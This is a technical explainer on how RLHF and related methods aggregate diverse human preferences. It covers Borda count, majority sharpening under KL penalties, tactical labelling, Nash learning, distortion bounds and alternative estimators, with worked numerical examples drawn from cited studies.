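Developers usually get the responses by sampling from a language model, which tends to produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of one response can change the rewards of the others, so an answer's score depends partly on how often the model paraphrased other answers. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, so that ten paraphrases together count for about as much as one answer. The remedy depends on how developers choose to measure similarity. It also still ranks responses by votes, so it makes the ranking more stable without bringing it closer to average utility.

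### How often do the two rankings differ?

These examples are invented, with numbers chosen to make a point. To see whether the same things happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a vehicle, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers split the respondents into Republican-leaning (45%), Democratic-leaning (48%) and others (7%), and estimated each group's reward for each option from how often the group picked it.

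When rival options were sampled uniformly, the third option had the highest Borda count, though each group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. It was the first choice of the Republican-leaning group and the second choice of respondents with no leaning. Shifting 20% of the sampling probability between options changed the Borda winner.

Shirali and colleagues report that Borda count and average reward agree on most of the Pew questions, so the electric-vehicle question is an exception. Sampling matters somewhat more often. By changing how often each option appears, they could change the Borda ranking for 306 of the 1,519 questions (20%) and the top option for 136 (9%). For half of the 306, shifting 23% or less of the sampling probability was enough.

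These figures probably overstate the rate of agreement under people's real utilities. The researchers assumed that a group's reward for an option is the logarithm of the share who picked it, up to a constant. This reward reflects how common an opinion is within the group, but not how strongly anyone holds it. Votes mislead most when intensity differs most between people, as with the grant information, and this method cannot detect those cases.

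Another experiment in the same paper used a language model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and simulated users who wanted long, short or medium-length text. A reward model trained in the ordinary way agreed with the users' average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Training only on labels that all three types of user agreed on raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. In both cases, training on the disputed labels as well lowered agreement by about four percentage points, a noticeable but modest drop.

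Siththaranjan and colleagues studied another kind of hidden context, in which labellers apply different criteria. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, people judged some comparisons by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each kind of label separately and on both together. They tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful output. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one.

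| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on both gave the harmful answer the higher score a quarter of the time. Harmful answers tend to be more helpful than refusals, so they can win enough of the helpfulness comparisons to come out ahead overall. (The main aim of the study was a reward model that gives a distribution of scores, which a later section covers.)

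The researchers had to hide the context deliberately to get this result. Most prompts in the harmlessness part of the original data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which criterion to apply. The researchers removed this clue by having GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. As with the mixture of datasets that Zeng and colleagues used, differing standards do less damage when the prompt shows which one applies, but a prompt may not include that information, such as the family's income in a question about college applications.

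The theorem also assumes that every response can have any score, which isn't true of real reward models. Halpern and colleagues examine rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. For some populations, the fitted reward ranks two responses the wrong way round even though everyone prefers the same one. Pure Borda count never makes this mistake, but a fitted reward can because the same weights have to fit all the comparisons, and getting one unanimous pair wrong may improve the fit on many others. The proof shows that this failure is possible, not how common it is.

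### The incentive to misreport

If a reward model works like an election, labellers may have a reason to vote tactically. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude this from a well-known weakness of Borda count, which is that voters can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

Suppose 100 labellers rank three of the earlier answers to the question about sleep: the tight paragraph, the full page and the rambling paragraph. Of these labellers, 55 prefer the tight paragraph to the full page, 45 prefer the full page, and all 100 put the rambling paragraph last. If they all vote honestly, the tight paragraph gets 55% against the full page and 100% against the rambling one, which average to a Borda count of 77.5%. The full page has a Borda count of 72.5%.

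Now suppose that 11 of the 45 falsely claim to prefer the rambling paragraph to the tight one. The tight paragraph's share against the rambling one falls to 89%, its Borda count falls to 72%, and the full page wins, even though nobody lied about how the two leading answers compare. The lie works because each answer's score depends on how it does against all the others, including ones that have no chance of winning.

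The other side can do the same. If all 100 labellers vote for the rambling paragraph whenever it appears beside their favourite's main rival, the tight paragraph wins again with 55%. But the rambling paragraph now gets 50% and beats the full page, which gets 45%, even though everyone thinks the rambling paragraph is the worst of the three. A policy trained on that reward would learn to prefer the rambling paragraph to the full page.

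Paid labellers seldom have much reason to vote tactically, and they would need some idea of which answers are serious rivals. The incentive is stronger where votes affect somebody's business. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated tactical voting on public data from LMArena, which also uses Bradley–Terry fitting to rank language models. They found that it could raise a model by up to 20 places.

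Replacing Borda count with a method designed for diverse preferences does not necessarily remove the incentive to misreport preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the incentive remains under two such methods, MaxMin-RLHF (which Chakraborty and colleagues tested on film reviews) and Pessimistic Social Welfare. Under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single tactical labeller can, in the worst case, reduce the trained policy's value to almost nothing.

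## What does training against that reward do to minority preferences?

If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% prefer another, the fitted reward scores the first only 0.41 higher, but a policy trained on that reward may give the first response 98% of the time. How much training exaggerates the majority's preference depends mainly on β, the strength of the KL penalty.

### How a small majority becomes a large one

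Take a prompt with two possible responses, and let q be the probability that the policy gives the first. If the starting model gives it with probability q₀, RLHF maximises

$$q\,r_1 + (1-q)\,r_2 - \beta\left[q\log\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}\right]$$

At the best q, a small increase gains exactly as much reward as it costs in penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = \log\frac{q_0}{1-q_0} + \frac{r_1-r_2}{\beta}$$

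If the first response gets a share p of the votes, the fitted gap r₁ − r₂ is log(p/(1 − p)), so

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\times\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The policy's odds equal the population's odds, raised to the power 1/β, times the starting model's odds. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves an equivalent result for both RLHF and DPO. It reports that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100.

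If 60% of people prefer one of two responses, the odds in its favor are 1.5 to 1. With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both responses equally often, the trained policy's odds of giving the majority's response are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

| Share of votes | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.1 | Policy at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
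| 70% | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Training can almost eliminate the responses favoured by a long tail of small groups. Consider again a population with one group of 40% and thirty groups of 2% each. Suppose there are 31 possible responses, and each group has a different favourite and is indifferent among the other thirty. When people compare the large group's favourite with a small group's, 40% choose the first, 2% choose the second and the rest split evenly, so the result is 69 to 31. The small groups' favourites tie with one another. If the starting model gives all 31 responses equally often, training at β = 0.1 makes the large group's favourite about 3,000 times as likely as any other. It then appears 99% of the time, and the other thirty responses together appear 1% of the time, even though 60% of people favour one of them.

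Sharpening can also help a small group when nobody opposes its preference. If 2% of people prefer one response and everyone else is indifferent, that response wins 51% of comparisons. At β = 0.01, the policy then gives it 98% of the time.

### Preference collapse

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term "preference collapse" for training that makes a policy virtually ignore minority preferences. In their simplest example, which has no KL penalty, the policy with the highest average reward gives one response every time if 51% of people prefer it.

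*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) restates this result and adds that Xiao and colleagues showed that collapse is worst for underrepresented groups. But their experiments compare a policy with its reward model and do not divide people into groups.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the mismatch between the votes and a policy trained with a KL penalty to the starting model, not to the power 1/β. Even at β = 1, the policy matches the votes only if the starting model gives both responses equally often. If the starting model gives the minority's response 99 times as often as the majority's, a policy trained on a 60–40 vote still gives the minority's response 98.5% of the time. At β = 0.1, it would do so 63% of the time. The starting model and the power therefore both matter, and they can have opposite effects.

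Xiao and colleagues examined how lopsided starting models are by sampling pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. One response in a pair was often vastly more probable than the other. They suggest that length may be the reason, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. But each of these probabilities is for one exact wording. A model might answer half of all questions with a long plan and still give any particular plan a tiny probability, because there are many ways to word one. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how strongly the models favour one kind of answer.

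Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability across responses, but keeps the penalty for responses that are improbable under the starting model, to prevent gibberish. The divergence between each policy's relative probabilities and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. But Llama-2-7B's output became less varied, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79, and its average response more than doubled in length.

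### Splitting the penalty in two

The KL penalty does two jobs, which Slocum and colleagues separate:

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_0)$$

The entropy H(π) is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. The cross-entropy H(π, π₀) is high when the policy gives responses that the starting model finds improbable. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight, α:

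$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] + \alpha H(\pi) - \beta H(\pi,\pi_0)$$

With two possible responses, the trained model's odds of choosing one over the other equal the starting model's odds raised to the power β/α, multiplied by the population's odds of preferring that response raised to the power 1/α. Ordinary RLHF is the case where α equals β. If α = 1 and the starting model gives both responses equal probability, the trained model chooses a response that 60% of people prefer 60% of the time.

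Slocum and colleagues call this proportional representation. With more than two responses, the result depends on the votes following a particular extension of the Bradley–Terry model, and it can fail when many people are indifferent. In the example with 31 groups, the large group's favourite would appear only 7% of the time at α = 1, although 40% of people rank it first.

Slocum and colleagues ran their experiments on versions of Mistral-7B with β = 0.1. When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, the model trained with DPO kept reusing the same doctor's name. Raising the sampling temperature is a common way to get more variety because it makes improbable tokens more likely, but it soon produces nonsense. The researchers compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at a raised temperature, using three measures of quality and three of diversity, and Soft Preference Learning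 offered a better trade-off in all nine combinations. It also helped on hard maths problems when the model had 128 attempts, though ordinary DPO did better on easy and medium ones.

More diversity eventually lowered quality, and the method worked best with α somewhere between β and 1. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noisy labels may be one reason for the drop in quality. Another possible reason, based on the formula, is that a large α weakens the starting model's influence. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, if the reward model scores two responses equally and the starting model gives one a millionth as often as the other, the trained model gives it a quarter as often.

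Most of these tests measure how varied the output is, but more variety does not necessarily satisfy more people. Suppose 60% of people prefer one response, 40% prefer another, and the policy can't tell who is asking. A policy that gives the majority's response 98% of the time satisfies about 60% of requests. A policy that gives the two responses 60% and 40% of the time satisfies 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). It raises the minority's success rate from 2% to 40%, but lowers the majority's from 98% to 60%.

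Variety is more useful when people can ask for several answers and choose one. Four samples from the proportional policy include the minority's response 87% of the time, compared with 7% for the sharpened policy.

If the 40% were mistaken, sharpening would be an improvement, because it would remove errors, as a majority vote does. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, one of the training datasets Slocum and colleagues used, and they acknowledge that much of this disagreement is thought to be random noise.

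### An impossibility theorem

Chakraborty and colleagues, who proposed MaxMin-RLHF, also proved a theorem about how badly a single reward can serve a group. Let r_u be the reward function of group u, and measure how well a policy serves that group by

$$F_u(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_u(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The alignment gap is the difference between the score of π_u, the best policy for that group alone, and the score of the policy trained on the shared reward:

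$$\text{Gap}_u = F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})$$

The theorem gives a minimum size for this gap:

$$\text{Gap}_u \ge \frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}$$

Here η_u is the group's share of the feedback, and ε measures how unusual its preferences are. ε is the distance between group u's choice probabilities and those of another group j, minus the largest distance between group j and any remaining group. The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response. D limits the size of those features, λ is smaller when the features overlap more, and L is larger when the policies give some responses very low probabilities.

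The gap must be large when a group is small and its preferences are unusual. The group's size has a fairly small effect, since going from 20% of the feedback to 2% raises 1 − η_u only from 0.8 to 0.98. The theorem is also of little use for long-tailed preferences, because if all the groups are equally different from one another, ε is zero and so is the guaranteed gap.

Chakraborty and colleagues present the theorem as showing that a single reward cannot align a model with diverse preferences. But the gap compares a shared policy with one made for a single group, and no shared policy can avoid a gap for everyone. A standard identity gives its exact size for any policy π:

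$$F_u(\pi_u) - F_u(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u)$$

The gap is zero only when π is identical to π_u, so one policy can't eliminate the gap for two groups whose π_u differ. For example, suppose one group values the first response at 1 and the second at 0, another group has the opposite values, and the starting model gives both responses equally often. At β = 0.1, the two groups' gaps add up to at least 0.86 for any shared policy. A policy that gives each response half the time leaves each group with a gap of 0.43.

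The same limit applies to MaxMin-RLHF, which also trains one shared policy. The theorem is therefore evidence that sharing a policy has a drawback, but not that averaging is worse than other ways of choosing the shared policy.

The stated bound is also stronger than its proof supports. Near the end, the proof shows that the gap is at least λ/(4Lβ²) times the square of the reward mismatch, which is the distance between the weights in the shared reward and those in the group's own reward. An earlier lemma shows that this mismatch is at least ε(1 − η_u)/(4D). Squaring it gives

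$$\frac{\varepsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2}{16D^2}$$

but the proof squares only the denominator and leaves ε(1 − η_u) as it was. The argument thus supports a bound that is quadratic in diversity, not linear. For a group with ε = 0.1 and a 20% share, the published bound is 12.5 times too large.

Another step drops the constants that make each policy's probabilities add up to 1. These constants matter because adding 5 to every reward doesn't change the best policy, so a group's reward can differ from the shared one while its gap is zero. These errors affect the size of the guaranteed gap, but the exact identity still shows a gap whenever the shared policy differs from the group's own.

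### Experiments with a single reward

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested single-reward training, always with simulated annotators. In the film-review experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In 80% of the comparisons, the preferred text was the one a classifier rated as more positive. In the other 20%, representing the minority, it was the shorter one. After training, the model wrote very positive text that was longer than the minority wanted.

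They attribute the extra length to the minority's small share of the data, but that can't fully explain it. The majority hardly cared about length, so if two texts were equally positive, the shorter one should have received about 60% of the votes (the minority's 20% plus half of the majority's 80%). Sharpening should then have favoured short texts. Longer texts may have been easier to make positive. Between two texts of equal length, the more positive one should have received about 90% of the votes, which gives a reward gap more than five times as large as the one for brevity. The policy would then produce more positive text at the expense of brevity whenever the two conflicted. Unlike the gap in the theorem, this failure was avoidable, since MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short.

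For a larger test, they had GPT-4 play two groups of users. One wanted answers an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. They trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two groups and measured how often it predicted each group's choices. The last column below is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by group size.

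| Ratio of users | Majority | Minority | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 68.9% |

The reward model's accuracy for the minority fell mostly between 1:1 and 2:1, where it dropped below the 50% expected from guessing. Yet for a randomly chosen user, the model was about as accurate at 10:1 as at 1:1, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy on a representative sample would not notice the problem.

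Tulu2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, was then trained on these rewards, and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of the original model. Judged by the minority's standards, the trained model won 52.0% of comparisons when the groups were equal in size and 45.1% when the majority was ten times larger. Two other pairs of groups, one divided over brevity and the other over friendliness, showed similar drops of about eight points, while the majorities' win rates changed by less than a point. Each test used only 50 prompts, so any one of these drops could be due to chance, but the minority's win rate fell in all three tests.

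### When one group supplies ten times the data

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, studied how large a group must be to control the learned reward completely. They prove that the reward ranks all outcomes exactly as one group does if that group's share of the data exceeds

$$\frac{T-1}{N+T}$$

T is the number of possible outcomes. N is the smallest number of other outcomes that the group ranks between any pair of outcomes that people disagree about. The proof relies on the link between fitted rewards and Borda count. With three outcomes, a share above two-thirds is always enough. With 100, the theorem may require more than 99%, but a smaller share may be enough in practice.

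Their main experiments used simulated robots instead of language models. Simulated users disagreed about where a robot should go or how fast, but all wanted it to obey the same safety limits. Lin and Brown fitted one reward to everyone's choices, added it to the reward for a new task, and trained a policy on the combination. They compared balanced data with data in which one type of user supplied ten times as much data as each other type.

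With the unbalanced data, performance fell by at least 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the score of a method that knows the true safety rule. When the learned reward had a large weight, the robots stayed safe on every task but did well only on tasks that suited the majority. Averaging thus preserved the preferences everyone shared but lost much of what only the smaller groups wanted. Lin and Brown's method learns separate behaviours for different users and then combines them, and its performance fell by less than 0.02.

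Imbalance may not explain the whole drop. Each smaller group supplied 1,000 sets of comparisons in the unbalanced data and 5,000 in the balanced data, so the reward model also had less information about those groups. But Lin and Brown's own method had the same shortage of data, and its performance hardly fell.

Lin and Brown also ran a small language-style test in which one simulated user supplied 80% of the data and another supplied 20%. The policy chose between ready-made responses from three categories, some of them harmful, instead of writing its own text. The new tasks ranked the categories in an order that neither user shared. When the learned reward had a low weight, the policy often chose harmful responses; a high weight prevented this but led to poor performance on the new tasks. Their method chose no harmful responses and scored 0.75 on the tasks, compared with 0.95 for a policy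 that ignored safety.

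## Is an average the wrong goal, or only badly estimated?

A reward model fitted to everyone's choices does not rank responses by average utility. This could mean that developers should stop averaging people's preferences, or that they have not actually been averaging them. In the college-application example, leaving out the grant information lowered average utility by 1.2, so a developer who maximised the true average would have kept it. An average depends on how much people gain or lose as well as how many of them there are, so maximising it can protect a minority with a lot at stake.

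One practical argument for averaging is that when a policy can't tell who is asking, choosing the response with the highest average utility maximises the next user's expected satisfaction. Shirali and colleagues add that a shared policy may be better even when developers could personalise, for example when a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

There is also an ethical argument for using an average. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered an impartial planner who chooses on behalf of a group. If the planner and every member rank gambles by expected utility, and the planner is indifferent whenever all the members are, then the planner's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) cites this theorem to justify average utility as the target of alignment. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab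 and Yang, 2025) makes the weaker claim that a high average is necessary but not sufficient for serving a diverse population.

### What choices reveal about rewards

Shirali and colleagues defend averaging on different grounds. Choices reveal only the differences between a person's rewards, so adding 3 to all of Ben's rewards would not change his choices. A rule for combining people's rewards should therefore give the same ranking whatever constant we add to each person's rewards.

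The table applies this test to two answers to the sleep question, with invented rewards.

| Answer | Ana | Ben | Average | Lower of the two | Ben plus 3 | New average | New lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 |
| One line | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

The plan's average is 0.5 higher both times. The max-min objective favours the answer whose worst-served person does best. It favours the single line the first time and the plan the second, even though Ana and Ben would make the same choices both times.

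Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak regularity conditions, only affine combinations pass the test. An affine combination multiplies each person's reward by a fixed weight, adds up the results and may add a constant. If constants make no difference, the comparison between two responses can depend only on how much each person's reward changes from one to the other. The effects of successive changes must then add up, and a continuous function with this property is linear. This argument determines the ranking but not the formula, because the exponential of an average ranks responses in the same order as the average. The result rules out max-min and Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's utilities.

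The theorem does not require equal weights, since a rule that counts only Ana's reward is also affine. Shirali and colleagues choose equal weights because they think unequal ones need a strong justification. But they acknowledge that the choice is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

Weighting people equally also requires their rewards to be in comparable units. A reward model fitted to a person's choices estimates their utility multiplied by κ, which measures how sharply they choose between options. If Ana chooses twice as sharply as Ben, her fitted rewards are twice as large for the same utilities, so an equally weighted average gives her utilities twice the weight of his. Shirali and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that everyone follows the same choice model.

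One way to defend max-min is to measure everyone's rewards from a common baseline. Aouad and colleagues include an "outside option" worth 0 to every user, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* gives one reference model a value of 0 for everybody. Neither does this to defend max-min, but the theorem relies on the freedom to add constants to users' rewards, and a common baseline removes that freedom. If rewards measure gains over the baseline, it is clear who gains least.

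However, the choice of baseline can then decide the result. Suppose an empty reply is worth 0 to both Ana and Ben on the original figures. With that as the baseline, max-min picks the single line. If the baseline is instead a rambling paragraph worth 0 to Ana and −3 to Ben, Ben's gains become 3 and 4, and max-min picks the plan. No number of votes can establish which baseline is fair, or whether Ana and Ben are equally well off at it. Max-min is therefore a coherent goal, but it requires a judgement from outside the choice data.

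### How to estimate the average

Developers who decide to maximise the average may not be able to estimate it from anonymous votes, because two populations can cast identical votes and still have opposite average preferences, as shown earlier. Shirali and colleagues also prove that no M-estimator can determine from anonymous votes how much people's rewards vary. M-estimators include most methods that work by minimising a loss over the data.

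Knowing which two labels came from the same person helps a great deal. Suppose half of users value response b at 2 more than response a, and the other half are indifferent, so the average gap is 1. With κ = 1, b gets 69% of the votes, and an ordinary reward model estimates a gap of only 0.80. If all users were alike, the chance that the same user would pick b twice would be 0.69², or about 47.7%. The actual chance is 51.3%, because someone who picked b once is more likely to prefer it. The difference of 3.6 percentage points is the variance of users' choice probabilities. Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct the fit, which raises the estimated gap in this example to 1.01.

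The researchers train a model on pairs of labels that one person gave to different prompts, then use it to predict how a person would label the same pair of responses twice, so nobody actually has to do so. They tested the correction in a small simulation with three types of user, whose favourite responses were at −10, 0 and 10 on a circular scale. Ordinary DPO favoured responses near 0, while the corrected version favoured those near −10 and 10, where the average reward was highest.

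The correction is an approximation, and it can fail when people differ a lot. Suppose half of users put b ahead by 3 and half put it behind by 1. The average gap is again 1, but with the correction, no positive gap fits the votes.

With more data, developers can recover the exact average reward gap if one user of each type labels every pair and they keep only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that a unanimous vote favours b are the product of the types' odds, so the logarithm of those odds is the sum of the types' reward gaps. In the example with gaps of 3 and −1, both types pick b 25.6% of the time and both pick a 3.5% of the time. The ratio is 7.4 and its logarithm is 2. Dividing by the number of types, also 2, gives the correct average gap of 1. This is why training only on unanimous labels brought the reward model closer to the average in the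 experiment with long, short and medium texts.

But unanimity is rare in a long tail. With 31 types that each pick b 70% of the time, only about 16 pairs in a million would be unanimous. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that trains the policy directly and reaches the correct answer must discard every pair on which the types disagree. They instead suggest fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the scores. This uses all the data, but developers must know the types and train a model for each one.

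*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* does not use types, and studies how many times each person must compare the same two options. Let Δ be the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking must get right. If we estimate each person's utility difference between the two options in the obvious way and average the estimates, the number of comparisons needed per person can grow with 1/Δ². For better methods, it grows only with log(1/Δ), and the paper proves that no method can improve on this. One version uses a random number of comparisons and needs only a constant number on average.

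One of the better methods relies on a series for the log-odds, where p is the probability that a person picks the first option:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}$$

With d comparisons, we can estimate the sum of the first d terms without bias. If p is 73%, one comparison recovers 46% of the true log-odds on average, and five recover 93%. If p is 99%, five comparisons recover less than half, and it takes about a hundred to reach 95%. So how much people care is hardest to measure when they choose most reliably. The method also assumes that the answers are independent, but a real person would remember their earlier answers.

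### How much average utility does a method lose?

A policy may come close to the best average utility even if developers can't measure that average exactly. Gölz and colleagues study this using distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 2 means the method always achieves at least half of the best achievable average utility.

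They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same κ, and that data are unlimited. The range matters because adding a constant to everyone's utility changes the ratio between average utilities. Averages of 0.5 and 0.1 have a ratio of 5, but adding 1 to everyone's utility reduces it to 1.36. The case against RLHF based on distortion therefore needs an anchor, just as max-min does.

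If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

For large κ, D is close to κ/2. If people choose the worst possible response over the best one 1% of the time, κ is about 4.6 and D is 2.34.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 2.3% of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other response at 0.01. With κ = 4.6, people split 50–50 on every pair of responses. No method can identify a from these votes, even though its average utility is 2.3 times that of any other response.

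#### Nash learning

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a method that Gölz and colleagues later proved achieves this limit. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. The method then looks for the solution to a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its answer:

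$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, so neither policy can improve its payoff by changing on its own. Because the game is symmetric, the equilibrium policy π* wins at least half the time against any other policy. In practice, a KL penalty applies to both players. During training, the preference model estimates the probability that the policy's answer beats one from a mixture of the policy and the starting model, and that probability is the reward.

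Munos and colleagues illustrate how Nash learning differs from RLHF with three types of people. Suppose 30% prefer y₂ to y₁, 35% prefer y₁ to y₃, and 35% prefer y₃ to y₂, and each type is indifferent about the other pairs. Each response then beats one of the others and loses to the other, as in rock, paper, scissors. Without a KL penalty, RLHF always gives y₁, which has a slightly higher Borda count than the others. Nash learning gives y₁ and y₂ 35% of the time each and y₃ 30% of the time.

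This variety depends on the cycle. If one response beats every rival, even by 51 to 49, Nash learning without a KL penalty always gives that response, so it would leave out the grant information. In the population with one group of 40% and thirty of 2%, it would always give the large group's favourite. Nash learning's advantage over RLHF is a better worst-case average, which is not the same as protecting small groups.

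Gölz and colleagues' proof of that advantage is short. Although the logistic curve bends, a straight line bounds it, so the vote for x over y satisfies

$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{4}\,\bar u(x) - \big(\sigma(\kappa)-\tfrac12\big)\,\bar u(y)$$

where ū is average utility. The same inequality holds for policies. Let x be the Nash policy and y the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy gets at least half the votes, so the left side is at least 0. Rearranging shows that the best policy's average is at most D(κ) times the Nash policy's.

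There is little evidence yet on how well this works in practice. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and used a large language model, PaLM 2, to judge the summaries. PaLM 2 rated those from one version of Nash learning above those from RLHF in 60% of comparisons. However, Munos and colleagues warn that a fair comparison is difficult because the two methods use different learned models, and say they did not aim to show that either was superior. The test also relied on a single judge, so it can't show how well either method serves people who disagree.

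#### When RLHF does much worse

Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at least about κ for large κ, and at most of order κ². With a limit on the KL divergence from the starting model, Gölz and colleagues show that it can grow exponentially in κ. (They prove that a fixed limit and the usual penalty are equivalent for suitable strengths.)

Their example has three responses, a, b and c, with κ = 4.6. In it, 3.4% of people value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at about 0.22 and b at 0. Most people prefer a to b, and a's average utility is about six times as high. But b gets slightly more votes against c than a does, because its few supporters strongly prefer it. The fitted reward therefore ranks b above a if nearly all the comparisons involve c.

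This would do little harm if the policy could give *c*, the best response. But suppose the starting model gives *a* and *b* equally often, and *c* so rarely that training can't raise *c*'s share to a useful level within the KL limit. RLHF then moves the policy to *b*, which gives about a sixth of the average utility that *a* would. In a similar example with κ = 10, the average utility of *a* is more than 600 times that of *b*.

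Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses in the data and those of the starting model. They analyse RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off rewards beyond a set limit. For a representative range of KL strengths, they find a distortion of order κB, up to logarithmic factors, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its probability under the starting model. If the two distributions match, the distortion is of order κ, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

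The two results are compatible, since Gölz and colleagues had left the matched case open. Their example also depends on a very large mismatch. If the starting model gave c once in a million responses, RLHF could raise c's share to about 7% within the same KL limit. At κ = 4.6, the trained model's average utility would be within a factor of about 1.2 of the best achievable, instead of 6.

| Setting | Distortion of RLHF for large κ | Distortion of Nash learning for large κ |
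|---|---|---|
| No KL limit | Between κ and order κ² | About κ/2 |
| KL limit, data unlike the starting model | Can be exponential in κ | About κ/2 |
| KL limit, data matching the starting model, clipped rewards | Order κ | About κ/2 |
| The two responses in a pair are not sampled independently | Can be unlimited | About κ/2 |

Nash learning avoids the problem because the probability that people prefer a to b does not depend on how often c appears in the data. But with limited data, its preference model may still be inaccurate on rare pairs.

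Developers can keep the mismatch small by collecting votes on their own starting model's answers. This is harder with public datasets, whose answers usually come from other models. The starting model's answers may also leave out views that people would vote for, as in the five-country survey. Asking for more varied answers helps, but it moves the data away from what the model would normally say.

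### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues try to recover the average while keeping a single reward model and anonymous votes. They first show that if rewards are weighted sums of features, and the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution, ordinary fitting produces a weighted average of people's rewards. Each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. The variance is 0.25 on a pair where someone is equally likely to choose either response, but only about 0.01 where they pick one response 99% of the time, so people with strong preferences count for less.

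The Sign Estimator changes only the loss. Ordinary fitting chooses the reward that best matches vote shares, whereas the Sign Estimator chooses the reward whose ranking agrees with the most individual votes. It recovers the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are symmetric, so that for everyone who departs in one direction, someone else departs equally far in the other. The majority then always favours the response with the higher average utility.

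Long-tailed preferences can easily break this assumption. Aouad and colleagues criticise RLHF with an example in which 70% of people slightly prefer a response and 30% strongly dislike it, much like the college-application example. But the Sign Estimator also follows the majority, so it can get both examples wrong.

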